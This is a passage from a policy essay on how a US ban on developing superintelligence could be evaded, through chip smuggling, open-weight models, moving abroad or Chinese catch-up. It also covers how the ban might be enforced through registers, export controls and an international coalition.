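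Smuggled chips can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, which a rich developer would pay. But smuggling leaves discrepancies between records kept by different people. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. National trade figures can also conflict. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* notes that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

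An American agency should therefore compare records from chipmakers, customs, utilities and owners. Its inspectors should also make a random sample of chips perform a timed calculation, because a dummy server may have a genuine serial number but can't do the calculation. Chipmakers should have to stop supplying a buyer who can't account for earlier purchases. A buyer who hides chips within the United States doesn't have to smuggle them across a border, but can be searched under a warrant.

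### Models already released

A developer can avoid most of the expense of training by downloading a model someone else has trained. Rahman estimates that a dispersed network able to match the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B would cost about $441 million, but anyone can download that model for free. Secret training on that scale makes sense only for a developer who wants a better model than the best free one.

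No national law can recall an open-weight model, because people in many countries have copies on their own drives. A court order against Meta would not delete those copies. American law also can't prevent Chinese developers, who now make the best open-weight models, from releasing more. Downloading a model leaves little evidence, and a small server can run most of them for a few users.

Heavy use is easier to detect. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) points out that running an open-weight model at scale still takes specialized chips, which are usually in large data centers and cost more than most people can afford. This gives regulators a place to intervene. The paper warns that networks with no central operator could eventually take away that point of control, though no network had become fully decentralized by mid-2025.

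The main defenses here are therefore the chip register, the cloud reports and a limit on post-training like the treaty's. Congress could also forbid American companies to publish new models above the threshold, and require websites and cloud providers to stop distributing any model the department lists. Online services already compare uploads with digital fingerprints of known child abuse images and could check model files in a similar way. Altered copies would often get through, so these rules would deter casual users more than determined developers. Courts might also object to the restrictions on publishing.

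Existing open-weight models give anyone evading a ban a head start, but they don't defeat the ban by themselves, since none of them is superintelligent. The head start grows with every new release until the releases stop.

### Moving abroad

A company that can't train a model in the United States might move the project to a country without a ban. Its staff could fly there, and it could send an 800-gigabyte model over a 10-gigabit-per-second line in about 11 minutes. Replacing the hardware would be harder, since 10,000 H100s cost about $310 million. The move would leave plenty of evidence, such as leases, visa applications, resignations and chip orders, but the United States would have difficulty responding to it.

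Congress can regulate what Americans do abroad. In *Blackmer v. United States* (1932), the Supreme Court upheld fines against an American living in France who had ignored subpoenas to testify in the United States. But courts presume that a statute applies only within the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise, as the Court stressed in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010). A ban should therefore state that it covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies wherever they work.

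Senator Hawley's January 2025 bill, S. 321, is a model for this. It would prohibit "United States persons from advancing artificial intelligence capabilities" within China (text on GovInfo). A narrower rule has had some effect. In October 2022, the Commerce Department barred Americans from supporting advanced chip production in China without a license, and several Chinese companies soon lost American staff.

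A rule on citizens' conduct would miss many of the best researchers, because they are foreign nationals who could go home. Even an American might be safe in a country that allows the work, since extradition usually requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. The United States has no extradition treaty with China.

Giving these people a reason to stay may be cheaper. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the group behind the treaty, suggests funding safer research jobs for former AI developers, which would also make those developers more expensive for a rogue state to hire. If a few hundred people are critical, paying each $1 million a year would cost a few hundred million dollars annually, less than the cost of one large cluster.

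Companies with assets or customers in America are easier to reach than individuals. Since 2012, American sanctions on Iran have covered foreign subsidiaries that American companies own or control, and a ban could use the same test. A company could escape it by selling the subsidiary or moving its headquarters, so the law should require the department's approval before anyone transfers a frontier model, training code or a large cluster abroad.

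Export controls reach further still because they apply to the chips. The Commerce Department's November rule covers American-origin chips worldwide, even those inside foreign-made machines. Morrison Foerster notes that data centers already providing significant computing to Chinese companies must get a license within 90 days to continue. The Straits Times' *US to curb China’s access to AI chips* (2026) predicts this will hurt Chinese companies that train models in places such as Malaysia and Thailand.

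The rule would do little to stop an American developer who moved to Malaysia, because it is aimed at Chinese customers and exempts many American companies from licensing. Under a ban, an export license would have to forbid unapproved training by any customer and let American officials check for it. The November rule also formally withdrew an export control on model parameters that the Trump administration had decided not to enforce. A ban would need to restore such a control. Otherwise, a company could send its best model abroad and then move its staff there.

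### How long the American lead would last

Export controls may also have little effect on a Chinese company that already has enough chips. The technology policy think tank ITIF argues in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that the ban would give China a strategic advantage without eliminating the risks. In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months after an American pause began.

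That estimate has held up fairly well. In late 2026, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones. The American lead is probably somewhat longer than public comparisons suggest, because the leading companies have stronger models they haven't released.

Catching up, however, only brings the Chinese company to the point where the Americans stopped. Suppose American companies would have needed *D* more months to build superintelligence, the Chinese are *g* months behind, and they progress at *s* times the American speed. An American ban then delays superintelligence by

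delay = (*D* + *g*) / *s* − *D*

If Chinese developers progress at the same speed, the delay is just *g*, or six months. If they progress at half that speed and *D* is 24 months, the delay is three years. So the size of the lead may matter less than how fast they can progress without the Americans.

Chinese companies have so far stayed close to American ones with far fewer chips, which suggests that *s* is not much below 1. But they have learned much from American papers and products, and a ban would leave them with less to copy. Researchers leaving America would have the opposite effect.

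### Whether a coalition could hold back the rest

The MIRI team concedes that a halt by the leading country alone would most likely not be enough. It argues that a coalition could hold back countries outside it by controlling chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Outsiders could not buy new chips or rent the coalition's, and their old ones would wear out. The coalition would also block imports of outsiders' AI services. Members would get shared computing and help paying for monitoring.

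Chip production figures support this argument. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects China's output of AI chips in 2026 to be 1–2% of America's, and says Huawei does not plan to match Nvidia's H200 until late 2027 at the earliest. The Hudson Institute cites the same group's estimate that American production this year will equal about 6.9 million Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 62,000 to 160,000 for Huawei.

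The chips China already has are a much bigger problem for the coalition. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the computing available to China, in the range of 2.7 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, though the first includes Western cloud services, which the coalition could cut off. A tenth of that capacity, running at 40% of full speed, could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in about 11 days.

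Waiting for those chips to wear out would take years. Rahman cites Meta's training of Llama 3.1, which had about one hardware failure per 50,000 chip-hours. Even if every failure had destroyed a chip, half the chips would still be working after four years of constant use.

The United States would also have to stop supplying China with AI chips. In January 2026, the Commerce Department allowed case-by-case exports of chips as powerful as the H200. The Institute for Progress (2026) estimated that the rule could permit exports of up to a million chips, with about four times the computing capacity of all the chips China could make that year. Other members of a coalition would also be tempted to sell.

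The argument for a coalition is much stronger if China joins. Scher and colleagues think that even if an agreement between the two countries weren't enforced globally, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Denying that developer chips would lengthen the delay, because hardly any country outside the coalition could build an advanced chip industry quickly. The MIRI team acknowledges that countries that already own large clusters would still have to join.

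The team offers North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world can respond to states that pursue dangerous technology. North Korea is a weak example, because it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006 and still has nuclear weapons despite severe sanctions. Advanced chips are probably harder for a country to make alone than a simple nuclear bomb, since even China can't yet build machines that match the Dutch ones used to print them. But a coalition against superintelligence may not be able to tolerate even one failure.

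Better algorithms are the other threat to the coalition. If algorithms improved sixfold a year, a country with a hundredth of the coalition's computing could make up the difference in about 31 months. A country with few chips would probably improve its algorithms much more slowly, and the MIRI team expects catching up to take many years.

### Evasion that would defeat a ban

A ban can work despite considerable evasion, as long as no evader builds superintelligence. A company that once trained on 100,000 chips and now hides 1,000 needs 100 days for work that used to take one. It also can't advertise for staff, raise money openly or sell the result to ordinary customers, which lowers the expected gain from breaking the law. Most dispersed training and domestic chip hoarding would probably fall short of superintelligence, as would most use of old open-weight models, provided that large-scale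 retraining remains visible.

Small projects would become far more dangerous if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence with a few hundred chips. The agency would then have to find almost every cluster, and a registration limit of 16 chips would be too close to the number needed. Restrictions on research are meant to prevent or delay such a discovery, but Congress should also let the agency lower the registration limit quickly if one occurs.

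A foreign government could defeat the ban immediately by continuing to develop superintelligence with its own chips. It could protect its developers from arrest, hire researchers who left America and keep foreign inspectors out of its data centers. A secret American program would have some of the same advantages. Export controls might slow a Chinese program by months or years, but only an agreement that China accepted, or a willingness to disrupt the program by force, could stop it.
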